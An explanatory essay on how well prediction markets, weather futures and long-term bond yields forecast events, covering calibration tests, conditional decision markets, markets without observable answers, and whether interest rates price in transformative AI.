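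The favourite–longshot bias has several possible explanations, and only some of them involve a mistake by traders. Whelan, in *How Do Prediction Market Fees Affect Prices and Participants?*, shows that fees can produce a form of the bias even in a model where prices would otherwise equal true probabilities. Kalshi's fee creates an expected loss of about 6% on a fairly priced 5-cent contract and about 0.3% on a fairly priced 95-cent contract. The loss is larger on the longshot, as in the bias, but it is far smaller than a loss of 60%, and the bias also appears before fees.

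Bürgi and colleagues also consider whether the 2.6% return is fair compensation for risk. They cite Paul Samuelson's argument that someone who would refuse a gamble once should also refuse a series of them. But a trader with logarithmic utility, the cautious kind in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, would take this gamble. If a share costs 90 cents and has a 92.3% chance of winning, for a return of 2.6%, that trader should stake about 23% of their wealth. For traders of ordinary caution, risk is therefore a weak explanation of why the return persists, and the small sums on offer are a better one.

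In the model that Bürgi and colleagues prefer, traders overestimate small chances. If the true probability is *q*, the average belief is *q* + β(0.5 − *q*), and values of β between 0.06 and 0.12 fit the data best. At 0.09, the average trader thinks an event with a 2% chance has a chance of about 6%. With β at zero, the model cannot reproduce the losses on both sides of the market. Other traders may simply enjoy owning long shots. In jonbecker's data, buyers of Yes at 1 cent lost 41% on average, which jonbecker attributes to a preference for betting that things will happen. If so, these buyers paid for entertainment and may not have misjudged the odds.

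### A market full of silent insiders

The problem is worse for Awad's argument, which depends on prices reflecting the outcome itself. Suppose 100 contracts trade at 60 cents and 60 of them pay. Those prices are efficient relative to information that excludes the outcomes. Either nobody knew the outcomes, or somebody did and prices didn't reflect what they knew, and the prices are equally well calibrated in both cases.

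The other tests might not separate the two. Suppose each of the 100 contracts has one insider who knows the result and either doesn't trade or trades as carefully as the insider in Kyle's model. Price changes look random to everybody else, Yes and No prices add up to a dollar, prices respond at once to public announcements, and no rule based on public data makes money. This market would pass every test described above even though somebody knew the answer to each question.

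To test strong-form efficiency, researchers have to identify people who knew the outcome from a source other than the price. The criminal cases against insiders provide a few examples, which count against the strong form. Large studies of calibration do not identify such people, so they cannot fill this gap in Awad's argument.

### How many contracts a test needs

Tests on near-impossible events also need a lot of data. If a fraction *q* of contracts pay and *n* contracts are independent, the standard error of the measured frequency is √(*q*(1 − *q*)/*n*). To tell *q* from another frequency that differs by *d*, at two standard errors, a researcher needs

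*n* = 4*q*(1 − *q*)/*d*².

For a true frequency of 2% and an alternative of 1%, this gives 4 × 0.02 × 0.98/0.01² = 784 contracts.

| True frequency | Alternative | Independent contracts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45% | 400 |
| 50% | 49% | 10,000 |
| 2% | 1% | 784 |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 7,984 |

If contracts priced at 2 cents really pay out 1% of the time, a researcher with a sample of 784 contracts would expect about 8 payouts instead of 16, and would fail to detect the difference about half the time. An 80% chance of detecting it would require about 1,300 contracts. Polymarket lists roughly one Second Coming contract a year, so collecting even the smaller sample from those contracts alone would take about 800 years.

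One election gives an efficiency test almost no statistical power. Before the 2024 US election, forecasting sites without real money gave Trump about a 50% chance, while real-money markets gave him about 60%. Astral Codex Ten calculates that someone who was 90% sure the 50% figure was right should have been 88% sure after Trump won. Saiegh argues in *Forecasting the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election* that options on the S&P 500 share index predicted Trump's chances better than polls or prediction markets did. The comparison may show how each method responded to events, but nobody can observe the true probability of an election that happened once.

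The figure of 784 also assumes independence. If *n* contracts all have a correlation of ρ with one another, they are worth only

*n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent ones, which can never exceed 1/ρ. Many of the 2,500 markets that Clinton and Huang studied depended on the same national swing in votes. With a correlation of only 0.05 between every pair, they would be worth about 20 independent contracts. The real correlations vary and some are negative, since a win for one candidate is a loss for another, but the headline number greatly overstates the evidence.

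Repeated prices of the same contract add even less, because they share one outcome. *The Price is (Almost) Right* (2026), a Princeton thesis on Polymarket's calibration, uses 1,875,570 daily prices from 188,509 markets, about ten per market. Bürgi and colleagues use clustering to allow for correlation among contracts on the same event and among prices of the same contract. Their sample of more than 12,000 events is large enough to detect the favourite–longshot bias after this adjustment.

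### Which questions get a price

Exchanges do not list a random sample of questions. According to Saguillo and colleagues, anyone who proposes a market to Polymarket must name a source that will settle the question and show that traders want it. An article in Asterisk estimates that sport accounts for about 90% of the money traded on Kalshi, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections together account for more than 80% on Polymarket. From about 194,000 markets, the article identifies 6,797 that might be useful to people other than gamblers.

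Efficiency results from popular subjects may not apply to neglected ones. In 2021 Kalshi listed weekly contracts on Covid cases and vaccinations, which attracted an average of $8,000 each. One contract, on whether German cases would exceed 35,000 in a week, traded at 3 cents shortly before the Omicron variant arrived, and then paid out. A single unlikely outcome is weak evidence that the price was wrong, but few people had a reason to look for pricing mistakes with so little money at stake.

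More trading does not reliably make prices more accurate. Asterisk found that heavier trading was associated with better accuracy only in markets open for at least 90 days. Bürgi and colleagues, who looked at contracts' last ten days, found about as much bias in heavily traded contracts as in most lightly traded ones.

Calibration also varies by subject. Le (2026), in *Decomposing Crowd Wisdom*, analysed 292 million trades in 327,000 contracts on Kalshi and Polymarket. On Kalshi, the contract's subject, the time left, the combination of the two and the size of the trade accounted for 87.3% of the variation in calibration. The direction of the error can also change. Cheap contracts on Kalshi win less often than their prices imply, whereas the long-shot bets on military events that the Anti-Corruption Data Collective studied won more than half the time. Using the Kalshi average to correct a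 10-cent price on a military strike downwards would probably make the price less accurate.

### From resolved questions to unresolved ones

Researchers can measure calibration only on questions that resolve. Suppose an exchange lists 1,000 contracts at 20 cents. Of these, 900 resolve and 180 of those pay out, so the resolved contracts are perfectly calibrated. The true frequency across all 1,000 is 28% if the other 100 events all happened unobserved, and 18% if none did. When no question of a given type resolves, the true frequency could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Calibration on resolved questions is evidence of accuracy on unresolved ones only if there is some reason to think the two groups are similar.

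Efficiency tests on contracts that resolved can sometimes be evidence about the price of one that did not. If a storm destroys a weather station on 20 July, the contract on the temperature there may never resolve properly, but its price on 19 July came from the same traders, using the same forecasts, as the prices of thousands of other contracts. The contract's failure to resolve had nothing to do with how well they priced it.

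The case is much weaker when traders know from the start that nobody will learn the answer. A trader who notices that an ordinary contract is underpriced can buy it and wait to be paid. If no payout is coming, the only way to profit is to sell at a higher price, so traders have to predict one another's opinions. If a committee or a vote will decide the payout, they have to predict that decision, and a good record on such contracts would be evidence only that traders can predict such decisions.

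Results from play-money markets suggest that feedback may matter more than money. Hypermind, which runs a free forecasting market, reports that its calibration and Brier scores are about equal to those of Polymarket and Kalshi (Hypermind, 2026). This is the company's own report, but it fits the long record of good calibration that Asterisk attributes to Metaculus, where nobody bets. Forecasters on both sites find out whether they were right. On a question that never resolves, they get neither that feedback nor a payout, and studies of resolved contracts cannot measure how much worse their estimates become.

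## Contracts on counterfactuals and on questions with no observable answer

Some questions with no checkable answer are counterfactual, such as what would happen to a company's share price if the board fired its chief executive. Others concern facts that may never be discovered, such as where a virus came from. People list contracts on both, but they have to name an observable event that decides the payout.

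### Conditional contracts

A conditional contract works like a binary contract, except that the exchange cancels it and refunds the traders unless a stated condition is met. For example, a trader might pay 42 cents for Yes on whether a company's shares will trade above $100 in a year, on condition that the owner fires the chief executive this month. If the executive stays, the trader gets the 42 cents back. If the owner fires the executive, the contract pays $1 if the shares are trading above $100 a year later and nothing otherwise. Traders neither gain nor lose on refunded trades, so the fair price is the probability of the outcome given that the condition is met.

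The economist Robin Hanson builds the same bet from ordinary contracts in his 2002 slides *Conditional Markets*. Suppose a contract that pays $1 if the United States moves troops costs 30 cents, and one that pays $1 if it does and a war follows costs 6 cents. The implied chance of war given a troop movement is then 6/30, or 20%. Hanson has argued since 1999 that organisations could use such prices to make decisions, and he calls the governmental version futarchy. A company would compare the price conditional on firing the executive with the price conditional on keeping them, and choose the option with the higher price.

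### Decisions that reveal hidden information

In *Prediction market does not imply causation* (2022), the pseudonymous blogger Dynomight objects that conditional prices have the same weakness as observational studies. A conditional price estimates how often the outcome occurs when the condition is met, which can differ from the effect of bringing the condition about. Suppose a treaty to cut carbon emissions does nothing, but rising emissions frighten voters into demanding it. Emissions would then be higher in cases where governments sign the treaty, and the conditional price would make the treaty look harmful.

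A company can avoid this kind of reverse causation by deciding before the outcome occurs, but a hidden cause could still affect both. Dynomight imagines a billionaire who has bought the company and may hate the chief executive enough to fire them and then ruin the business. The invented numbers below show how much this could distort the price.

| New owner | Probability | Fires the executive | Shares pass $100 if fired | Shares pass $100 if kept |
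|---|---|---|---|---|
| Friendly | 80% | 10% | 70% | 60% |
| Hostile | 20% | 90% | 30% | 20% |

Firing the executive raises the chance of success by 10 percentage points under either kind of owner. Averaged over both kinds, the chance is 62% if the executive is fired and 52% if not.

Traders can't see which kind of owner the company has, but a firing would be strong evidence. The executive loses the job in 26 of 100 cases, and the owner is hostile in 18 of those 26. The conditional price after a firing is therefore 0.69 × 30 + 0.31 × 70, or about 42 cents. If the executive stays, the owner is almost certainly friendly and the price is about 59 cents. Both prices are correct, but a shareholder who compared them would think that firing the executive lowers the chance of success by 17 points.

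A play-money contract from 2022 raised the same difficulty. Traders gave an 18% chance that somebody would launch a nuclear weapon in combat that year if NATO declared a no-fly zone in Ukraine, and Dynomight calculates that prices implied 5.4% if it did not. Dynomight thinks the difference probably reflected the danger of NATO and Russian aircraft fighting. But a declaration would also have shown that NATO's leaders were more aggressive than people thought, and nobody could separate the two effects using the prices alone. NATO never declared a no-fly zone, so nobody found out whether 18% was right.

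### The coin market

An obvious defence is to let the prices make the decision, so that a hostile owner has no say. Dynomight replied with a thought experiment about two coins, and in 2025 a user called Bolton Bailey turned it into an actual market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money. Hanson, in *Futarchy's Minor Flaw*, quotes the rules:

1. Coin A is an ordinary coin that lands heads 60% of the time.
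2. Coin B is a trick coin that lands the same way every time. There is a 59% chance that it always lands heads.
3. Everyone learns the truth about coin B 24 hours before trading closes.
4. At the close, the organiser flips the coin with the higher price. Its contracts pay out on heads, and the exchange cancels all trades on the other coin.

Anyone choosing a coin before the announcement should choose A. But traders pushed coin B up to 90%, according to Manifold's newsletter, *Manifold becomes a battleground for a long-standing debate*. Another user created derivative markets on both coins to try to correct the prices, but the gap remained.

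The traders had a good reason to pay so much. If coin B turns out always to land heads, its price rises, the organiser flips it and the contract pays $1. If it always lands tails, its price collapses, the organiser flips coin A and buyers of B get their money back. A buyer at 90 cents therefore has a 59% chance of gaining 10 cents and almost no chance of a loss. Hanson allows for a small probability α that the market ends up choosing the wrong coin. The fair price of B before the announcement is then

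0.59(1 − α) / (0.59(1 − α) + 0.41α),

which is 90 cents when α is about 14%.

The newsletter calls the set-up artificial because traders knew the exact odds and knew that the answer would be revealed before the choice was made. Exact odds are rare, but news often comes out between a trade and a decision. A better defence is that the bias had disappeared by the time the market closed, when everyone knew what coin B would do.

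Dynomight answered this defence with a variant in which the bias can last until the decision. Each day there is one chance in 30 that the organiser settles the market at once and one chance in 30 that everyone learns the truth about coin B, so the two events are equally likely to come first. Coin B then has a fair price of 0.59/0.795, or about 74 cents, and an immediate settlement would choose it over the better coin. The loss here is only one percentage point, but by the same calculation coin B would still have the higher price if its chance of always landing heads were only 43%.

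### Separating the effect from the information

Hanson accepts that both coin markets produce misleading prices. He attributes this to new information appearing after traders set a price but before somebody decides. *Decision Selection Bias*, a post on Hanson's blog, argues that conditional prices mislead only when the decision uses information that the prices lack. An organisation could therefore let its insiders trade, or announce the time of the decision just before making it. In Dynomight's variant, it could open a new market before each possible decision, with "wait" as a third option.

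These remedies work if the decision-maker knows no more than the traders. In the company example, an owner bound to follow the market's choice would reveal nothing by firing the executive, and the prices should move to 62 and 52 cents. But a hostile owner wouldn't agree to be bound, and would be unlikely to trade in a way that exposed the plan. Hanson's remedies therefore depend on the decision-maker's cooperation, and Dynomight is right about what an ordinary conditional price means.

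Randomising the decision removes the problem more reliably. Dynomight suggests rolling a 20-sided die. If it lands on 1 to 19, traders get their money back and the decision-maker does as they please. If it lands on 20, a coin toss makes the decision and the bets count. *Decision Selection Bias* proposes a less disruptive method, rejecting at random about 5% of the changes that would otherwise go ahead.

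A reader of that post asked whether the contract would then have to be conditional on a random rejection. In the company example, it would. If 5% of the executives whom owners meant to fire were kept at random, the price conditional on keeping the executive would fall only from 58.9 cents to 58.5, because friendly owners would still have chosen to keep nearly all the executives who stayed. A contract that counted only the executives kept at random would trade at 32 cents. The price conditional on a firing is 42 cents, so the difference is 10 points, which is the correct effect.

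*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) explains that always choosing the option with the best forecast does not reliably reward honest forecasts, whereas a rule with some randomness can. But *Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) points out that such a rule sometimes requires the decision-maker to pick an option with a worse forecast. Few governments would use a rule like this to decide whether to impose a no-fly zone.

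Ordinary conditional contracts don't work for counterfactuals about the past, because everyone knows the condition is false. If people traded a contract on whether the First World War would have happened if Archduke Franz Ferdinand had survived 1914, the exchange would refund every trade. Pricing that question would require another way to decide the payout.

### Proxies

Some questions go unanswered only because checking them is expensive. *Replication Markets* (2020) describes bets on whether published findings would hold up if someone repeated the studies, although the organisers could afford to repeat only a few. If each study has a 5% chance of selection, the organisers can multiply the payoffs on the selected studies by 20. A trader's average payoff is then the same as if the organisers repeated every study.

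If nobody can check the answer at any cost, the contract can pay on an observable event related to it. The price then estimates the probability of that event. Let *q* be the probability that the claim is true, *s* the chance of the proxy event if it is true, and *f* the chance if it is false. The fair price is

*sq* + *f*(1 − *q*).

Metaculus' *Will any body of the US federal government conclude that COVID-19 originated* (2021) used a government finding of a laboratory origin as a proxy for the origin itself. Forecasters gave such a finding a 37% chance. If officials would announce it with probability 0.5 when the virus came from a laboratory and 0.25 when it did not, that forecast implies a 48% chance of a laboratory origin. If the probabilities were 0.6 and 0.3, it implies only 23%. Nobody can measure these two probabilities without knowing the true origins of many viruses. The proxy also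 proved hard to judge, and the question resolved as "Ambiguous".

*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (Lehmann, 2024) describes a method that uses a proxy less directly. People predict how much of the world's energy will come from nuclear fusion in 2100, and also whether a company will reach a fusion milestone by 2030. Each person's reward depends partly on how well people who gave the same answer about 2100 do on the 2030 question. Someone sceptical of fusion should then want to be grouped with other sceptics, and answering honestly puts them in that group.

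The method works only if people believe the answers to the two questions are correlated. A study in Warsaw used spending on reforestation as the proxy for willingness to pay for solar panels. Only 54% of the people surveyed expected the two to rise together, and 25% expected the opposite.

### Panels

An exchange can also ask a person or panel to rule on the question later. The price then estimates the chance of a Yes ruling. Even if whoever rules is honest and right 90% of the time, a $1 contract on a claim with a 5% chance of being true should trade at 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 95 = 14 cents, of which 9.5 cents comes from the chance of a mistaken ruling.

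Paying panel members for agreement can widen the gap between their verdict and the truth. When UMA holders vote on a disputed Polymarket result, the losing side forfeits tokens to the winners. Astral Codex Ten compares this to a Keynesian beauty contest, in which people try to pick the entry that others will pick. But it argues that the truth is the most natural answer for voters to converge on, and that an attempt to buy a false result would attract opponents hoping to collect the attacker's tokens.

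That argument holds when voters can look up the answer. On an unanswerable question, a voter who thinks a claim is probably true but expects most others to vote No should vote No. Traders who foresee this will also buy No, whatever they believe about the claim. Lehmann illustrates the problem with a game that rewards two players for giving a picture the same label. The game gives players a reason to withhold what they know. A player who recognises an Iberian lynx, for example, does better to write "lynx", because the other player probably won't know the species.

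### Markets that settle themselves

Srinivasan, Karger and Chen (2023), in *Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes*, designed a market that needs neither a proxy nor a panel. Forecasters arrive one at a time. Each has some private evidence, sees all the earlier forecasts and reports a probability. After every report the market ends with a small fixed probability. If the last report is *r*, a forecaster who moved the probability from *p* to *q* receives

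*r* ln(*q*/*p*) + (1 − *r*) ln((1 − *q*)/(1 − *p*)).

The final forecaster has seen everyone else's forecasts, so the final forecast serves as a stand-in for the truth. Someone who raises the forecast from 50% to 70% earns about 0.25 if the final forecast is 90% and loses about 0.26 if it is 30%.

A forecaster who believes the probability is 70% might report 95% to mislead later forecasters, which could pull the final report upwards and increase the payment. To prevent this, the market pays the last few forecasters a flat fee and scores only those who reported well before the end. By the end, plenty of new evidence has diluted the effect of any one of those earlier reports. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honest reporting is an equilibrium, meaning that nobody gains by lying if everyone else is honest.

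Their proof assumes that forecasters start from the same prior beliefs and update them rationally, and that their pieces of evidence are independent given the truth. *Carroll Mechanisms* (2026) concludes that honest reporting requires the shared prior. Suppose 70% of forecasters give a claim a 90% chance of being true, the other 30% give it 10%, and neither group will change its mind. A forecaster from the smaller group expects the final report to average 0.7 × 90% + 0.3 × 10% = 66%, and so earns most by reporting this prediction of other forecasters' views instead of their own estimate of 10%.

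Independence matters just as much. If a forged document convinces everyone that a claim is true, the final report will be high and everyone who raised the forecast will profit. A forecaster who recognises the forgery gains by saying so only if later forecasters are persuaded.

The market has other equilibria. If everyone gives the same number regardless of their evidence, nobody earns anything, so forecasters have a reason to prefer honesty. But in a market that opens at 50%, forecasters who all swapped the meanings of Yes and No would earn as much as honest ones. Srinivasan and colleagues consider such equilibria less plausible.

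A later paper, *Collective intelligence in science* (2026), proposes settling a play-money market by a random draw. If the final price is 70 cents, Yes wins with probability 70%. It argues that traders would share their evidence in a chat and trade as if the truth decided the result, although part of the argument is informal. Trading on a mistake that everyone shared would still be profitable, because the draw depends only on the price.

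Experiments on markets of this kind give mixed results. Lehmann describes one by Ahlstrom-Vij in which players estimated the share of black balls in an urn. Markets that paid their own closing price were as accurate as markets that paid according to the true share, but few players passed a comprehension test on the rules, and some may not have known which kind of market they were in. Slamka and colleagues tested three designs on a small sample. All three were slightly less accurate than an ordinary market, and none beat chance on yes-or-no questions.

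In the most encouraging trial, Karger and colleagues gave 1,284 people forecasting questions. Those paid for predicting expert forecasters' answers were about as accurate as those paid on real outcomes, and more accurate than those paid a flat fee. However, the people predicting experts had good reason to expect the experts to be right, which may not be true of people predicting their peers. In an experiment by Gao and colleagues, players paid for matching one another's reports soon agreed on false reports that paid better, while a group on fixed pay was more honest.

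### One virus, several prices

Manifold's *Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?* has a single judge, its creator. It settles only when the creator has examined the notable evidence, is at least 98% confident of the answer and expects no important new evidence soon. According to the rules, this will probably take many years, and the contract will stay open indefinitely if these conditions are never met. The creator promises to consult other users and not to bet.

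These rules affect the price even if traders care only about the final ruling. Suppose they think there is a 30% chance that the virus came from a laboratory. If conclusive evidence would eventually emerge in 40% of cases with a laboratory origin and 20% of cases with a natural one, the chance of a Yes ruling, given that there is a ruling, is 0.12/0.26, or 46%. If a natural origin were easier to prove and the two figures were reversed, the chance would be 0.06/0.34, or 18%, so the same belief about the virus can justify either price.

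The wording also determines what counts as a laboratory origin. A virus that researchers collected in the wild and then let escape unmodified counts. It also counts if a worker caught it from a stored sample, but not if the worker caught it while collecting samples outdoors.

Many traders are in effect betting on what other people will think, because a ruling is so far off. The price dropped 13 points when a recorded debate on the virus's origin came out, and another 12 after a blog reviewed it. Traders may have found the arguments convincing or expected that others would. The price was 52% in April 2025 and 25% a year later.

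Other contracts on the subject had different prices in April 2025. On Manifold, "Covid a lab leak?" stood at 60%, 8 points above the longer-running contract, and traders gave a 59% chance that we will ever know the answer. Traders in Manifold's *TRUE or FALSE* priced the claim that the US government had ruled in favour of a laboratory leak at 41%. That contract never settles, and under its rules traders should buy Yes if they expect more people to agree with the claim in future. Forecasters on Metaculus' *Will the Manifold market "Did COVID-19 come from a laboratory?" be higher* (2025) were asked to predict the Manifold price rather than the origin of the virus.

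Even a perfectly efficient price forecasts only the outcome that decides the payout. Suppose an exchange lists a contract on whether backward time travel is possible, which a vote of physicists will settle in 2040, and the physicists vote No. A time traveller from 2041 who remembered the vote would buy No until Yes cost almost nothing, even though their own arrival proved the physicists wrong.

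## What interest rates and weather futures say about the distant future

A binary contract on the climate in 2100 would be nearly useless, because at 4% interest the cost of locking up money for that long could by itself keep the price of Yes at about 95 cents. To learn what traders expect of the distant future, economists have therefore turned to assets people already trade for other reasons. Weather futures pay out within weeks, but two decades of their prices show whether traders have allowed for a warming climate. Government bonds can run for 30 years or more, and their interest rates should depend on what investors expect to happen in that time.

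### Twenty years of weather prices

The Chicago Mercantile Exchange offers monthly temperature futures for eight US cities. The contracts are based on degree days. Each degree Fahrenheit by which a day's average temperature exceeds 65 °F is one cooling degree day, and each degree below 65 °F is one heating degree day. A July in which all 31 days average 80 °F has 465 cooling degree days. A buyer who agreed to a price of 450 gains on the extra 15, and the seller loses the same amount.

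Schlenker and Taylor (2021), in *Market expectations of a warming climate*, compared these prices from 2001 to 2020 with weather-station records and with projections from CMIP5, an archive of climate-model results. The projections dated from 2006, according to Reason, so most of the weather they covered had not happened yet. Schlenker and Taylor estimated the trend in degree days in each of the three sources and tried to allow for ocean cycles such as El Niño. All three showed significant warming, with more cooling degree days in summer and fewer heating degree days in winter. Prices moved at about the same rate as the projections.

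Warming trends differed between cities and months, and the differences in futures prices were closer to those in the climate models than to those in the station records. These differences matter because a trader who just averaged the last ten years of temperatures would also have priced in some warming, a few years late. Schlenker and Taylor conclude that traders rely on scientific projections more than on recent weather. The exception was February in the north-eastern United States, where prices implied cooling. Newer research had linked cold spells there to the polar vortex, a mass of cold Arctic air, and the older models did not include this effect.

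These results are good evidence of what traders expect. Schlenker and Taylor point out that public statements about a politicised subject can be unreliable, whereas a trader who ignores warming loses money. Hedgers may pay a little extra for insurance against bad weather, but a constant premium would not affect the trend.

The prices are weaker evidence about the climate itself. If traders take their expectations from the models, the prices are not a second, independent forecast. The monthly payouts do provide a check, because traders who trusted bad models would have lost money to those who didn't. But that check covers only the years in which contracts have settled, and the study used prices from only 10 to 30 days in advance. BloombergQuint's *Markets Don't Buy Republican Skepticism on Climate Change* notes that investors might recognise warming as it happens without believing the more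 extreme long-term scenarios. Two scenarios that agree until 2020 and diverge after 2050 would have produced the same prices.

### From expected growth to interest rates

Long-term bonds cover the decades that weather futures leave out. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) use the interest rates on these bonds to ask whether investors expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the industrial revolution did. They consider AI that raises economic growth to more than 30% a year and AI that causes human extinction. They argue that the prospect of either would push real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates far above their present level, whereas Reinganum argued that time travel would push interest rates to zero.

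People who expect to be much richer next year have little reason to save, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer a higher rate to attract savings.

Let ρ be impatience, *d* the chance of extinction during the year and *g* the growth of consumption. With logarithmic utility, a dollar is worth half as much to someone who consumes twice as much. A dollar saved at a continuously compounded rate *r* becomes *e*^*r* dollars, and saving is exactly worthwhile when

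1 = *e*^(*r* − ρ) × (1 − *d*) × E[*e*^(−*g*)],

where E is the average over the possible growth rates. Solving for the interest rate gives

*r* = ρ − ln(1 − *d*) − ln E[*e*^(−*g*)].

If growth is certain and extinction is impossible, this reduces to *r* = ρ + *g*. With impatience of 1% and growth of 2%, the real rate is 3%.

Now suppose there is a 10% chance that growth will be 30% instead of 2%. The average of *e*^(−*g*) is 0.9 × 0.980 + 0.1 × 0.741 = 0.956, and the rate rises to about 5.5% (5.3% with annual compounding). This is lower than the 5.8% you would get by adding impatience to the average growth of 4.8%, because people care most about their savings if the boom doesn't come.

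The risk of extinction has a larger effect. With growth back at 2%, a 10% chance of extinction within the year raises the rate from 3% to 13.5%, because savings would be worth nothing after extinction, rather than about a quarter less. A high rate would not show which of the two outcomes investors expect, but a low rate is evidence that they expect neither.

### What the model implies for 30-year bonds

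In a January 2023 post, Chow and colleagues applied this reasoning to a 30-year horizon. They assumed that transformative AI would have a 15% chance of causing extinction and would otherwise raise growth from 1.8% to 30% a year. Without any prospect of such AI, their model gives a real interest rate of 2.8%. The table shows how much different forecasts would add to that rate.

| Chance of transformative AI | Increase in the 30-year real rate |
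|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | 0.5 percentage points |
| 20% by 2043 | 1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | about 3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | 6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | 13.0 points |

At the end of 2022 the actual US rate was 1.6%, and none of the real rates in Chow and colleagues' data had exceeded 5%. They concluded that markets were "decisively rejecting" transformative AI within ten years and were not pricing it as especially likely within 30 to 50.

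The first conclusion is much better supported than the second. Even without AI, the model overestimates the actual rate by 1.2 points, more than a 20% chance of AI by 2043 would add. Chow and colleagues reply that the change in the rate is more reliable than its level, but changes are hard to interpret too. The 30-year rate rose by two points during 2022, which they attribute mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy. Among movements that large, a one-point effect could easily go unnoticed, though a 13-point effect could not.

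Share prices are harder to interpret than interest rates, because the prospect of extinction, which would make shares worthless, lowers them, while the prospect of a boom might raise them. Even the effect of a boom is uncertain, because the higher interest rates that come with it reduce what future profits are worth today. The company that develops the technology might also have no publicly traded shares.

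### Whether rates follow growth

The argument holds only if interest rates respond to expected growth in practice. Chow and colleagues measured real rates directly, using bonds whose payments rise with inflation. In the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada, higher real rates tended to precede faster growth over the following 10 to 20 years. But the data contain few independent cases, since the US series begins in 1999 and covers only two separate ten-year periods before the end of 2022.

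A larger test used professional forecasts of growth and inflation from up to 89 countries. When forecasters raised their ten-year growth forecast by one percentage point, real rates rose by 0.2 to 1 point, about half a point on average. If that ratio held at much higher growth, a jump in growth from 2% to 30% would raise rates by about 15 points, instead of the 28 implied by logarithmic utility. That would still be far outside anything investors have seen. However, changes in expected growth explained at most a tenth of the variation in rate changes.

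The 2023 paper's test of cause and effect, which used announcements of new patents, was unfinished. According to the abstract of the December 2024 version, reproduced in Climateer Investing's *Transformative AI, existential risk, and real interest rates* (2025), higher growth expectations cause higher real rates. Other economists, using shorter-term rates or different measures of inflation, have found a modest or even negative relationship.

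The evidence that extinction risk affects interest rates is indirect. Chow and colleagues found almost no research on the question, so they cite studies of individuals. In Malawi, people saved more after a new AIDS treatment raised their life expectancy. People who learn early that they carry the gene for Huntington's disease, which shortens life, are 30 percentage points less likely to finish college. These studies support the idea that people invest less when they expect to die sooner. They may understate the effect of extinction risk, since a dying parent can still save for their children.

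Growth might also not reduce people's desire for money. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that economic growth is not a single thing, and *AGI cannot be predicted from real interest rates* argues that new goods could keep money desirable. If AI produced a drug that added 20 healthy years to people's lives, even the very rich might want more money to buy it, and so would save today. A commenter on the second article replies that new goods have historically weakened, but not reversed, the tendency for extra consumption to matter less as people get richer. Chow and colleagues accept that new goods could in theory cancel the effect of faster growth on interest rates, but the risk of extinction would still raise them.

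### Who would correct a wrong interest rate

Critics have argued that few bond traders think seriously about transformative AI. One reply is that every profitable trade depends on noticing something that others have missed, and that government bonds trade in some of the world's most liquid markets. Chow and colleagues also give examples of traders working out surprising facts. In one, the shares of lithium producers rose 461% after the first hydrogen bomb tests, although the government had not revealed that the bombs used lithium.

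That example concerns a fact that some people already knew, whereas nobody knows when transformative AI will arrive, and traders have no track record of predicting it. Someone who forecasts company profits well can bet on them many times, grow rich and gain influence over prices. Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so the best forecasters of it have not grown rich this way.

The size of the bond market is another obstacle. Private investors held about $17 trillion of US government bonds when Chow and colleagues wrote, so a fund that sold $1 billion of them would have sold about 0.006% of the total. A few well-informed traders can correct the price of a weather contract on Polymarket, but the long-term interest rate depends on the saving and investment decisions of people who own much of the world's wealth.

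A trader who bets on a rise in rates by selling bonds short also takes a risk, which is another case of limits to arbitrage. At a real rate of 1.6%, an inflation-linked bond that makes a single payment of $100 in 30 years costs about $62. If the rate soon rises by three percentage points, the price falls to $26 and the trader gains $36. If the rate first falls by one percentage point, the price rises to $84, and the trader may have to close the bet at a loss of $22 even if the forecast about AI is right.

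Chow and colleagues acknowledge that the trade carries risk, but they estimate that a three-point rise would cut the value of privately held US government bonds by about $2 trillion, with more than half of that loss on bonds of over ten years. They argue that investors would be unlikely to ignore such an opportunity. The potential loss gives holders of long-term bonds a strong reason to study the question. It is a weaker reason to expect a small group of believers to move the market, because each can gain only on the bonds they can afford to borrow and sell.

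### Bets that pay after the end of the world

A Yes share in a contract on human extinction by 2040 is worthless to anyone who holds it to the end, even if extinction is 90% likely, because nobody would be left to collect the $1 payout. A low price is therefore not evidence that traders think extinction is unlikely.

A No share in an extinction contract pays $1 in every future where somebody is alive to spend it, which makes it equivalent to a government bond. Its price should depend on interest rates, so the contract adds almost nothing to what bonds already show.

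Borrowing avoids part of this problem because the borrower receives the money in advance, so the bet works even if other investors never change their minds. In an example from Chow and colleagues, a person thinks there is a 50% chance that humanity will be extinct next year, and can borrow $10 at no interest. They expect to repay $5 on average, since they would repay nothing if humanity were extinct. They should keep borrowing until the interest rate reaches 100%.

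An investor who expects extinction can do little beyond spending their savings and whatever they can borrow. Lenders ask for collateral, the borrower must be able to repay if humanity survives, and one person can usefully spend only so much in a year. An investor who spots an underpriced share, by contrast, can keep buying it until the price is right. Interest rates would rise substantially only if a great many people who expected extinction spent and borrowed this way.

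Selling bonds short makes money only if other investors recognise the danger from AI and rates rise while there is still time to enjoy the profit. Chow and colleagues accept that the bet would fail if unaligned AI wiped out humanity overnight, but they argue that anyone who refuses to bet for this reason must believe both that the change will be sudden and that investors will not anticipate it.

A boom poses a milder version of the problem. If consumption grows by 30% a year, it increases tenfold in about nine years, and under logarithmic utility an extra dollar then adds only a tenth as much utility. The short seller does best if investors come to expect the boom well before it makes everyone rich. Low rates are therefore better evidence against AI whose effects investors could see coming than against AI that arrives without warning.

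### Bond yields around AI model releases

If investors take transformative AI seriously, news about AI should move bond yields, the interest rates implied by bond prices. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) tested this in *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* by looking at yields around the release of new AI models. Their first version covered 15 release dates, according to MIT Sloan. The July 2026 version covers 30, from ChatGPT in November 2022 to GPT-5.2 in December 2025.

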